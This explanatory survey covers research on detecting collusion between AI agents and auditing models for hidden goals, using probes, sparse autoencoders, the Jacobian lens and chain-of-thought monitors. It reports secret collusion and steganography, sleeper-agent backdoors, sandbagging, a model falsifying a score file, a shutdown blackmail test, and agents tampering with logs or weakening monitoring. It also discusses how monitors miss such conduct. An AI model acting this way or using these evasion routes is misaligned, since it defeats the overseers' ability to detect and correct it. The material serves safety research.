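# Interpretability and monitoring for detecting collusion between AI systems and checking their alignment

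## Collusion, hidden goals and what a detector's score means

Many AI applications now run on several language models. For example, one plans a job, others write code or search the web, and another reviews the result before a person sees it. Some of these models may coordinate toward an outcome that nobody approved, and any one of them may have an aim that it does not reveal. Research on detecting collusion addresses the first risk, research on auditing alignment addresses the second, and they share most of their tools. These include monitors, which check an agent's text, actions or internals and raise an alarm if something looks wrong, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network while it processes text.

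### Agents, groups and collusion

In this literature, an agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools and exchanging messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, reserves the term for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledges that the line between agents and other AI systems is often unclear. A group is a set of agents connected by channels. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) treats each channel as a shared log in which every agent on the channel sees every message. A channel may connect two agents or all of them. The operator is the person or company that runs the group.

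Operators want most of what agents do together. Two agents that openly agree to split a task are cooperating, and even a private channel is weak evidence of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, built a benchmark of simulated committees that includes 600 discussions in which some members had extra instructions, and usually a private channel, for an honest purpose.

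Collusion is coordination between AI agents toward an outcome their operator has not approved, so the same behaviour can be teamwork in one system and collusion in another. For example, sharing notes is part of the job for two agents on a research team but is collusion in a sealed-bid auction. Hammond and colleagues place the problem in settings that depend on agents not cooperating, such as markets or safety schemes in which one model checks another. They also note that collusion has no universal definition, and that economists and lawyers usually mean something secretive that comes at a third party's expense.

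Secret collusion is collusion that the agents also hide from whoever oversees them. Motwani and colleagues, who introduced the term for AI agents, had in mind collusion hidden through steganography, which conceals a message inside text or data that looks ordinary. Later work uses the term for any collusion hidden from the overseer.

The same paper uses simple algebra to show when an agent does better by hiding collusion. Suppose the agent's objective has two parts, a main goal (say, the value of an investment portfolio) and side conditions (no fraud). Collusion improves the main goal by some gain G, whether or not anyone notices. Open collusion also incurs a penalty P because it visibly breaks the side conditions, while secret collusion incurs none. If honest play is worth J, open collusion is worth J + G − P and secret collusion is worth J + G, so secret collusion beats honest play however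 large the penalty is. (Motwani and colleagues also rank open collusion below honest play, which holds only if P is larger than G.) A larger penalty therefore deters only open collusion, unless the chance of detection rises too. The argument requires no intention to deceive, only training that pushes an agent hard toward a badly specified objective.

Agents can also coordinate without sending any messages. Economists call this tacit collusion, and the standard example is pricing algorithms that arrive at high prices without communicating. Hammond and colleagues point out that the choices of two AI agents can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. Two copies of one model facing the same situation may reach the same conclusion without exchanging any messages that a monitor could intercept.

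Researchers also distinguish instructed collusion, where a prompt tells the agents to collude, from emergent collusion, which arises without instruction. Instructed collusion is much easier to stage in a laboratory, but emergent collusion is closer to what operators fear.

### Hidden goals and mistakes

A hidden goal is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose. Much bad behaviour has no such aim behind it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. A model is misaligned if it confidently gives an answer that it knows is false and that will pass a human check. An agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance.

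Much depends here on the word "knows", which Shah and colleagues use broadly enough to include a learned, "instinctive" bias. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines misalignment without referring to knowledge, as a discrepancy between a system's objectives and those its developers intended. But objectives are no easier to observe than knowledge, since an outsider has to infer both mostly from behaviour.

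One way to get some purchase on the question is to run the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, drew at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments and split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which repeats from run to run, as it would if the model were steadily pursuing the wrong goal, and variance, which changes from run to run. Variance's share of the total error, called error-incoherence, runs from 0 (every error is consistent) to 1 (every error is inconsistent). In all the settings measured, this share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer, which suggests that many failures on long tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

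As a test for hidden goals, though, the split can produce both false positives and false negatives. A model that has learned a wrong date will give it every time, and nobody would call that a goal. A goal that rarely affects the model's behavior adds almost nothing to the average error, so the test can miss it. Bias is also meaningful only where someone already knows the right answer. Consistent errors are therefore only a reason to look further.

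### What an alignment check would have to show

To establish that a model is aligned, a check would have to show that it pursues what its developers and users intend in situations nobody tested. Any set of tests covers a finite list of situations, and the model will encounter others in use. Generalizing from good test results to those situations requires an argument about why the model behaved well. Test results alone cannot distinguish a model that has the intended aim from one that passes every test because good behaviour on those tests happens to serve some other aim.

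Detecting one specific misbehaviour is a smaller task than detecting any aim the developers did not intend. For example, to detect whether some members of a committee are secretly steering its vote, a researcher can stage discussions in which this happens and discussions in which it does not. The researcher can then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations (the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text), and count the probe's errors on new discussions. Nobody can do the same for unintended aims in general, because nobody has a list of them from which to collect examples.

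An alignment audit, a systematic search for hidden goals or unwanted tendencies in a model, falls between these tasks. To score auditing methods, researchers build test models with implanted goals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or a habit of deferring to the user, and trained them further not to confess when asked. Because the researchers know which behaviour they implanted, they can mark an auditor's guesses right or wrong. The auditor also knows that there is a planted behaviour to find, whereas an auditor of an ordinary commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

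### What an overseer can inspect

Evidence about an agent comes from four places, and access to them is uneven.

| Material | What it consists of | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Tool calls, changed files, payments, votes | The operator; outsiders see whatever reaches their own systems |
| Messages | What agents send to one another and to people | The operator, on channels it knows about |
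| Written reasoning (chain of thought) | Text a model produces before it answers or acts | The developer; operators see all of it, a summary or nothing, depending on the provider |
| Activations | The network's internal numbers, layer by layer | The developer, and anyone running a model with public weights; outside auditors only if the developer agrees |

White-box access includes a model's weights and activations, and black-box access does not. Which kind is available depends partly on commercial arrangements. Mohsin and Rahman note that putting a probe on every agent is impossible in systems built on closed models that a company rents out over the internet. Motwani and colleagues make a similar distinction between two kinds of monitor. The weaker kind reads only the channels, while the stronger kind also reads each agent's internal state and can re-run the agent to see what it would do.

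Even within a row of the table, a monitor may see less than the label suggests. An operator sees only the messages sent through channels it set up, and agents can build others, as those that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 did by exploiting a flaw in a package manager. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor of agents' actions, reads the name of each tool and the inputs the agent gave it, but not what the tool returned. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, the monitor has every agent's activations and public messages, but not the private channel or the instructions. It therefore helps to compare what two detectors could see before judging which has the better method.

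### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector usually gives each case a score rather than a yes or no, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm.

Mohsin and Rahman's monitor scores each agent in each round, merges the scores into one risk value for the group, and raises an alarm the first time that value passes the threshold. There is no single right way to merge the scores. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) treats the task as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that nobody colludes or that some unknown subgroup does. A group of n agents contains 2ⁿ − n − 1 subgroups of two or more, which means four in a group of three and 247 in a group of eight. The best test probably depends on how many agents collude and how strong the evidence is for each one, and Rose and colleagues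 know of no test that is the most powerful against every possibility.

At a given threshold, a detector has a recall, which is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes this trade-off in one number. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

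Suppose three collusive runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four honest runs score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The collusive run scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one collusive and one honest run, so the AUROC is 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three collusive runs and flags one of the four honest runs. To avoid that false alarm, an operator would have to raise the threshold above 0.7, and the detector would then catch only one collusive run.

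Operators of busy systems are nearly always in that position, so recall at 1% false alarms is more informative for them. This is the share of real cases a detector catches when its threshold is set so that 1 in 100 innocent cases triggers an alarm. A high AUROC does not guarantee high recall at that threshold. One of Mohsin and Rahman's probes had an AUROC of 0.91 but caught only 45% of collusion attempts at 1% false alarms, while another had an AUROC of 0.99 and caught 86%.

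Measuring performance at such a low false-alarm rate takes many innocent cases. Mohsin and Rahman had 1,900 honest episodes in their main test, so 1% meant 19 false alarms; with 80 episodes, a single false alarm would have exceeded the limit. Setting the threshold requires no examples of wrongdoing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends setting it from the scores of harmless traffic, at whatever false-alarm rate the human reviewers have time for. This works as long as later harmless traffic resembles the traffic used to set the threshold. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe and its 1% threshold from committee votes to code review, the actual false-alarm rate was 2.5%, and in the reverse direction it was 4.0%, although the AUROC stayed above 0.96 both times.

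A monitor's false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per round or per discussion. If the rate is 1% per round and errors are independent, the monitor will flag nearly 4% of honest four-round discussions.

### Why rare events swamp good detectors

AUROC, recall and the false-alarm rate have something in common: none of them depends on how often collusion actually occurs. The reviewer's working day does. What the reviewer cares about is precision, the share of alarms that are real. If π is the share of cases that are collusive, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, then

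precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In a hypothetical case, an operator logs a million group runs, of which 100 are collusive. The detector has a recall of 0.9 at a 1% false-alarm rate, better than either of the probes above. It catches 90 of the collusive runs but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 1,680 hours. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

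An alarm raises the chance that a run is collusive from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112, which makes the detector a decent first filter. If a second check had the same error rates and erred independently of the first, applying it only to the flagged runs would leave 81 real cases and roughly 100 false ones. Independence is a big assumption, though, since an honest run that looks like collusion to one detector may well look like it to the next.

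The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the true rate of collusion, which nobody knows. If one run in a hundred were collusive, nearly half of the same detector's alarms would be real.

Measured detectors behave as the formula predicts. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied a related problem, agents that an outsider has redirected by planting instructions in the material they read. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 when 2% of sessions were under attack, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. That precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117, depending on how many of the innocent sessions resembled an attack. In the published evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, so the results give little indication of how low precision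 can be when attacks are rare. An extreme example is *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), where 144 of 165 test runs were failures and precision was 0.97 or higher. At a failure rate of 1%, precision would be about 0.06 by the paper's own recalculation.

A clean audit result makes a hidden goal less likely but doesn't rule one out. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal before an audit, and the audit finds half of such goals and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden goal. The audit finds 50 of them and passes the other 950 models, of which 50 still have a hidden goal. So a clean result lowers the chance from 10% to 50/950, or about 5.3%. To lower it to 1%, the audit would have to find about 91% of hidden goals.

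Half is a fair assumption. In *AuditBench*, an AI investigator identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with only ordinary chat access, and in 58% with the best of the added tools. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any one of ten guesses was right. An auditor of a real model would have no answer key to show which of the ten guesses to believe, so the example is generous in assuming no false alarms.

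## The case for looking inside the model

A model that is trying to mislead people can write whatever suits its purpose, so its answers are weak evidence about its aims. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compared asking a model whether it is honest to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants developers to examine a model's activations as well as its answers.

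The reasoning is that a liar can choose any words but has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. A car dealer who conceals two previous owners has to remember them to keep the story consistent under questioning. A neural network has to hold that memory in its activations or in text it has already written, and a developer can record both. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid "thinking" about deception. In their work on "multi-agent interpretability", Rose and colleagues at Oxford extend the idea to groups, whose members may differ internally from honest agents even when their messages look innocent.

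Amodei eventually wants a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix what they found, and scan it again. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was more cautious about scanning even very advanced AI. He would bet strongly on it within 5–10 years (2030–2035), but he worried that extremely capable systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

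Reading activations also has practical advantages. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) point out in *Telling FIBS* that it costs far less than having a second large model read every transcript, and that it would still work if models stopped writing out their reasoning.

### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers attached to it, the activation vector h. To build a probe for lying, researchers collect contrast examples, texts that are as alike as possible except that some contain a lie. They run these through the model, record h at a chosen layer and token, and look for a direction w along which the lies and the honest texts separate. A new text then gets the score

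score = w·h + b

which means multiplying each entry of h by the matching entry of w, adding up the results and adding a constant b. If h had only two entries, 1.2 and 0.4, and w were (2, −1) with b = −0.5, the score would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5. A score above the threshold raises an alarm.

The simplest way to find w is to average h over the lies and subtract its average over the honest texts. Logistic regression instead converts each score into a probability (a score of 1.5 becomes 0.82) and adjusts w and b until the probabilities predict the labels as well as possible. Either way, the probe learns about lying only from its training examples, so if most of the lies among them are fiction, w may well point toward fiction.

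### From sleeper agents to deception probes

Early results were very good. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a cue appeared. One of them wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers built a probe from two texts that didn't mention code or dates. The texts were the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". They subtracted one activation vector from the other and used the difference as w. This probe separated the prompts that would trigger bad code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993 when applied to the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written anything.

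The same method correctly found nothing in an ordinary Claude 2 model. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In some middle layers, the largest single source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to insert a security hole, so this was easy to detect. Anthropic warned that the training used to plant the behaviour might have made the signal unusually strong, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have a similar signal.

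*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on models that lie for a reason, for example to hide an insider trade or to deliberately score badly on a test (sandbagging). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model received simple factual statements with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The statements were the same under both instructions, and the probe skipped the last five tokens, where a statement becomes true or false, so it could learn only the effect of the instruction. The AUROC on the deception tests was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms on unrelated chat, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

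The probe also flagged some completely honest responses, and follow-up work found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model than the original Llama 3.3 70B, and got an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The probe scored 0.984 when a prompt openly told the model to lie, but only 0.374, which is worse than guessing, when the model was under pressure to contradict facts it had learned. In one case the model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, truthfully answered an awkward question about the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe classifies honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

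Some of the drop may come from the smaller model, but the information needed to detect deception was still in the model's activations. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the ten datasets, nine of the probes scored at least 0.993. The general-purpose probe was using the wrong direction. The researchers concluded that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it.

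Later work found that broader training data helps a lot. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on unfamiliar writing styles after varied styles were added to the training set. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources to train probes that combine many layers and tokens. They trained the probes to detect statements that the model believes are false. This target is narrower than deception, which is usually defined in terms of intent and so raises philosophical difficulties.

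Their main test used agents with secret instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for. After each tool call, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in "No" and then "Yes" as the answer, and compared the probe's scores for the two. On SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and coding jobs, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a 1% false alarm rate. On the largest Qwen model tested, the share of harmful steps flagged by the best probe was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the share flagged by a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open model. However, the text monitors could not read the agent's reasoning, and the probe's lead might be smaller against monitors that could.

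In some settings, probes with high AUROCs still have weak recall. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents under pressure to misreport their work, includes a probe for falsified claims that had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate on neutral turns.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe is useful only if researchers know which property to look for, and they may not know this when a model has a hidden goal. Researchers also can't simply read individual neurons. Models represent more concepts in their activations than they have neurons, which is called superposition, so most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things.

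A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of directions from a long learned list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each direction d is a feature, and f is how strongly it is active. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding h accurately and penalizes it for using many features at once, so nearly all the f values are zero for any given token. Researchers then collect the texts on which a feature is most active and label the feature by what those texts have in common, often with another model's help. Amodei reports more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent", but thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also strengthen a feature. When Anthropic did this with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought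 up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to use sparse autoencoder features to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and reported the results in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Classifiers built on a handful of features did clearly worse than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and the team moved its effort elsewhere. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared feature-based classifiers with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including ones with scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent advantage for the features. This isn't so surprising, since an autoencoder rebuilds h imperfectly and may discard information a probe needs.

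Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) gave their answer in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. If an investigator has labelled examples of harmful intent, a probe is the natural choice. Sparse autoencoder features are worth using when the investigator has no examples and wants suggestions. Amodei could also point to an exercise in which teams looked for a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, and some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. Both replies are reasonable, but they only support using interpretability to suggest what to investigate, which is some way short of a scan that reliably finds most problems.

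### Turning activations into words

Other methods try to produce a readable description directly. One approach copies an activation vector into a new prompt and has the same model describe it. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder turns the vector into text and then tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone, so a description that leaves out too much scores poorly. These methods can express relationships between concepts, which a single feature label cannot, but they take more compute and can produce plausible sentences with no basis in the activations.

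*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that needs less compute. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the activation h alters the model's final layer, at that token and all later ones, and averages the effect over a thousand prompts to produce a matrix J. Multiplying J by h and applying the model's usual last step, which turns final-layer activations into scores for words, gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to use at some point. Averaging separates what the model is generally disposed to produce from what it happens to produce in one text.

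The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, the model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the middle layers, and when the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. A single edit replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that many parts of the network read from one shared space of representations that the model can put into words. The space can hold only a few dozen concepts at once, and more than nine-tenths of the model's internal activity lies outside it. Without this space, Claude still wrote fluently but could barely do multi-step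 reasoning.

In one test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens. This looks like the evidence needed to justify looking inside models for signs of deception.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognizing the test.

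### Must a deceiver represent the deception?

The best direct test compares lies with truthful statements that read the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure and a reader can't tell which model is lying, but a probe distinguished the models' activations with an AUROC of 0.995. This strongly supports the idea that a lie can be detectable in a model's activations even when it isn't detectable in the text.

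A probe may not be needed to find it. The researchers also compared how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it had been truthful. Across eight models with implanted goals, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, though the goals were not very deeply hidden.

The probe's failures are more worrying for the argument. One of the eight models steered business customers toward a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with free users. The probe detected the lie almost perfectly when the model denied this goal to a business customer. When the model gave a free user the same denial, the probe caught 2% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may, in a sense, "believe" it has no hidden goal. Someone using the probe to audit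 the free version would find no sign of deception in a model that misleads business customers.

They offer a similar explanation for a model trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics. The probe reached only 0.63 on its denials, but 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Evidence from activation oracles supports their explanation, and they may be right. But if every miss can be explained by saying the model had no such belief, the claim that liars represent their lies becomes very hard to refute. It also becomes less useful, because an operator cares whether the model will do harm, not only whether it believes its own denial.

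A deceptive model could also escape detection if its deception became habitual, because Gurnee and colleagues found that well-practised skills bypass the shared space. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that space, Claude said a Spanish passage was in French but still continued it in fluent Spanish when asked. They acknowledge that a misaligned behaviour could become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it enough. A probe might still find a trace of the behaviour elsewhere in the activations, but researchers would have to know what to train the probe on.

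### Is the label right?

Researchers may mislabel even a clear signal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an example. When a model answers honestly, the true answer is also the one it is about to give, so a probe trained only on honest behaviour cannot separate "true" from "about to be said". When the model lied, probes trained this way had an AUROC near zero at the final layer, which means their ranking was almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts reached 1.000, so the activations still contained the truth.

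Changing the activations, as in the spider example, is a better check than correlation because it shows that the model uses what the label names. But this is much harder to do for deceit than for spiders, because there is no agreed list of what should change. Gurnee and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and found "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in its activations on ordinary coding requests. Those words were already present after the model had been trained on documents about cheating, before any reward had taught it to cheat. They might reflect an intention the model acquired from the documents, or just a topic that was common in its recent training.

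The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* raises the same doubt. It judged Gemini agents, whose activations outsiders can't see, so the researchers replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that. The probe's AUROC of 0.979 therefore comes from the activations of a model reading about another model's deception. A probe trained on a deceiver's own activations could also be detecting that the model is reading about deception, since every model reads the text it has just written.

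## The case for reading what agents write and do, and for combining imperfect checks

AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use language models to monitor agents, and these monitors typically read text rather than activations. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere argue that a model's written reasoning gives overseers an unusual opportunity to spot an intent to misbehave, though that opportunity may not last. People can read this reasoning without knowing how the network works.

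### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

The argument starts from the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never back down. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token and then reads that token. A model with 100 layers can therefore chain at most 100 layers of processing before it has to write something. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the chain can run through 100,000 layers.

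Long division is similar. Most people can divide 84 by 4 in their heads but need paper for a ten-digit number, and anyone who looks at the paper can see the working.

On sufficiently hard tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the externalized reasoning property. They think models still use words much as people do because they learn from human text first. The architecture doesn't require a model to reason in plain English, and a model could in principle give words private meanings.

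Models also reason in text when they don't have to. They have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after falling for planted instructions. This habit is useful for monitoring, but a model could lose it or learn to suppress it. Models' need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks is a more reliable basis for monitoring.

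This partly answers Amodei's complaint that asking a model whether it is honest is like asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers train a model's answers to look helpful and harmless. But they train reasoning models mainly on whether the final answer is right, and the reasoning matters only as a means to that answer. Like activations, the reasoning can therefore contain things that training would punish in the answer. This doesn't apply to older models that reason only because a prompt tells them to, since training pushes their reasoning to look good, as it does everything else they write.

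Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. A model needs to write down some of its reasoning on a hard task, but the incriminating part might be short enough to stay in its activations. Some serious harms may not take much reasoning, especially once people routinely trust agents with important jobs. Developers could also adopt designs that reason in activations, which would remove the need to write anything down.

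AI models still seem to need to reason in natural language to do hard tasks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the most advanced ones relied on it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking whether this reasoning can still be monitored by having an ordinary language model grade how legible it is and how much of it appears in the text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that a formal safety case would need more, including evidence that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing down its reasoning.

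### From transcript to alarm

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) shows how such a monitor works. METR gave agents a main task, such as extracting a password from a smaller model, and a side task to complete without attracting attention, such as installing software with a known security hole. A second language model acted as the monitor. Its prompt included the main task but not the side task, along with a transcript of what the agent wrote and did and an instruction to look for unrelated activity. The monitor then estimated the probability that the run should be flagged.

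METR also ran the agents without a side task and set the threshold so that 5% of these runs triggered a false alarm. For one pairing of agent and monitor, the threshold was only 0.12.

Monitors caught 52% of the runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task when they could see only its actions and output, and 80% when they could also see its reasoning. (METR's introduction gives the gain as over 50 percentage points, which doesn't match the 28 in its results.) Reading the reasoning therefore cut the share of missed runs by more than half. It made less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, or because monitors caught it very often anyway.

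These figures probably overstate how well the monitors work. METR used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and it did not try to get the agents to conceal their reasoning. Some older agents even said in their output that they were about to camouflage a hidden task. More capable agents were also better at getting side tasks past a given monitor, so an operator who upgrades the agent has to upgrade the monitor too.

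The monitors often detected the odd behaviour but gave it an innocent explanation. When an agent downloaded and ran a tool that looks for ways to break into a computer, GPT-4o's explanation was that this could be part of exploring every route to the password. In another run, the agent slipped a required phrase into its notes, searched the file for it and then added it again. A GPT-5 monitor without access to the agent's reasoning scored the run at 0.03 and described the notes as harmless record-keeping. METR thinks a person would probably have found the agent's behaviour suspicious.

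Better examples might help correct this leniency. Until recently, no public collection of realistic agent transcripts with reliable labels existed. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) supplied 10,919 such transcripts from 21 models.

Monitors that read text can also find problems in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the coding sessions it examined. At that rate, about one in four alarms would be real if the monitor had the 80% recall and 5% false-alarm rate from METR's test. Human reviewers could handle that more easily than if only one in a hundred alarms were real, as might happen with rare collusion.

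### Human review and the log

An alarm can stop an action before it happens or start an investigation afterwards. METR has described a monitor of the first kind, in which a model reviews each proposed action and, if the action looks harmful, pauses the run and passes the decision to a person. According to The Indian Express, METR identified four ways this could fail. The action might fall outside the monitor's criteria, it might never reach the monitor, the monitor might review it without detecting the problem, or the human reviewer might wrongly clear it.

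Even a monitor that reads transcripts well can fail if its criteria are poor. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told the newspaper about an OpenAI agent assigned to summarize public data on medical spending. When Australia's Medicare website blocked one route of access, the agent tried another. Arora thinks any monitor should flag that sequence. But a monitor can recognize an unauthorized action only if someone has specified what the agent may do, and Arora finds that many organizations haven't. He also warned that monitors tend to miss coordination that is visible only across a group of agents. A monitor that scores one transcript at a time is poorly suited to detecting it.

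All of this assumes that the transcript is accurate. Roughly one in five of the agents in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own activity records, so an operator should keep the main log somewhere the agents can't reach. The servers that run the model are a natural place, because they produce every token and can store the reasoning, messages and tool calls before any command reaches the agent's machine. A network gateway can separately record which sites the agent contacts.

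However, a server log may show only the command that started a program, not what the program did next. The operator needs records from the machine itself to see that, but an agent with administrator rights may be able to edit them. In October 2026 METR recommended treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

### Why combine checks that are individually unreliable?

Neel Nanda, one of Korbak's co-authors, runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He used to believe that only interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can fake its words much more easily than its thoughts. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) rejects that view. Nanda thinks supporters of the view are right about the flaws of judging a model by its behaviour but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. A researcher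 who finds no sign of deception inside a network may have missed it, and today's tools describe the network with substantial error.

Nanda doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. He suggests combining the best imperfect ones to raise the chance of catching a misaligned model and make deception riskier for it. He would include interpretability, but considers reading the chain of thought an easier place to start. A reader of his post objected that the models most in need of monitoring may well reason in a form nobody can read. That is a good reason not to depend on the chain of thought alone, and Nanda also opposes doing so.

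His team later changed its work to match, moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and toward methods it could test on current ones, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He told 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert" to probes because they are simple and they work. Google DeepMind has since published a plan for monitoring its internal agents, and expects this monitoring to need "increasingly costly measures" (quoted by Tech Policy Press in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*).

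The value of combining checks depends on whether they fail on the same cases. Suppose two checks each miss 30% of real cases. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, both miss 30% and the second check adds nothing. For anything in between, with ρ as the correlation between their misses,

share missed by both = 0.09 + 0.21ρ

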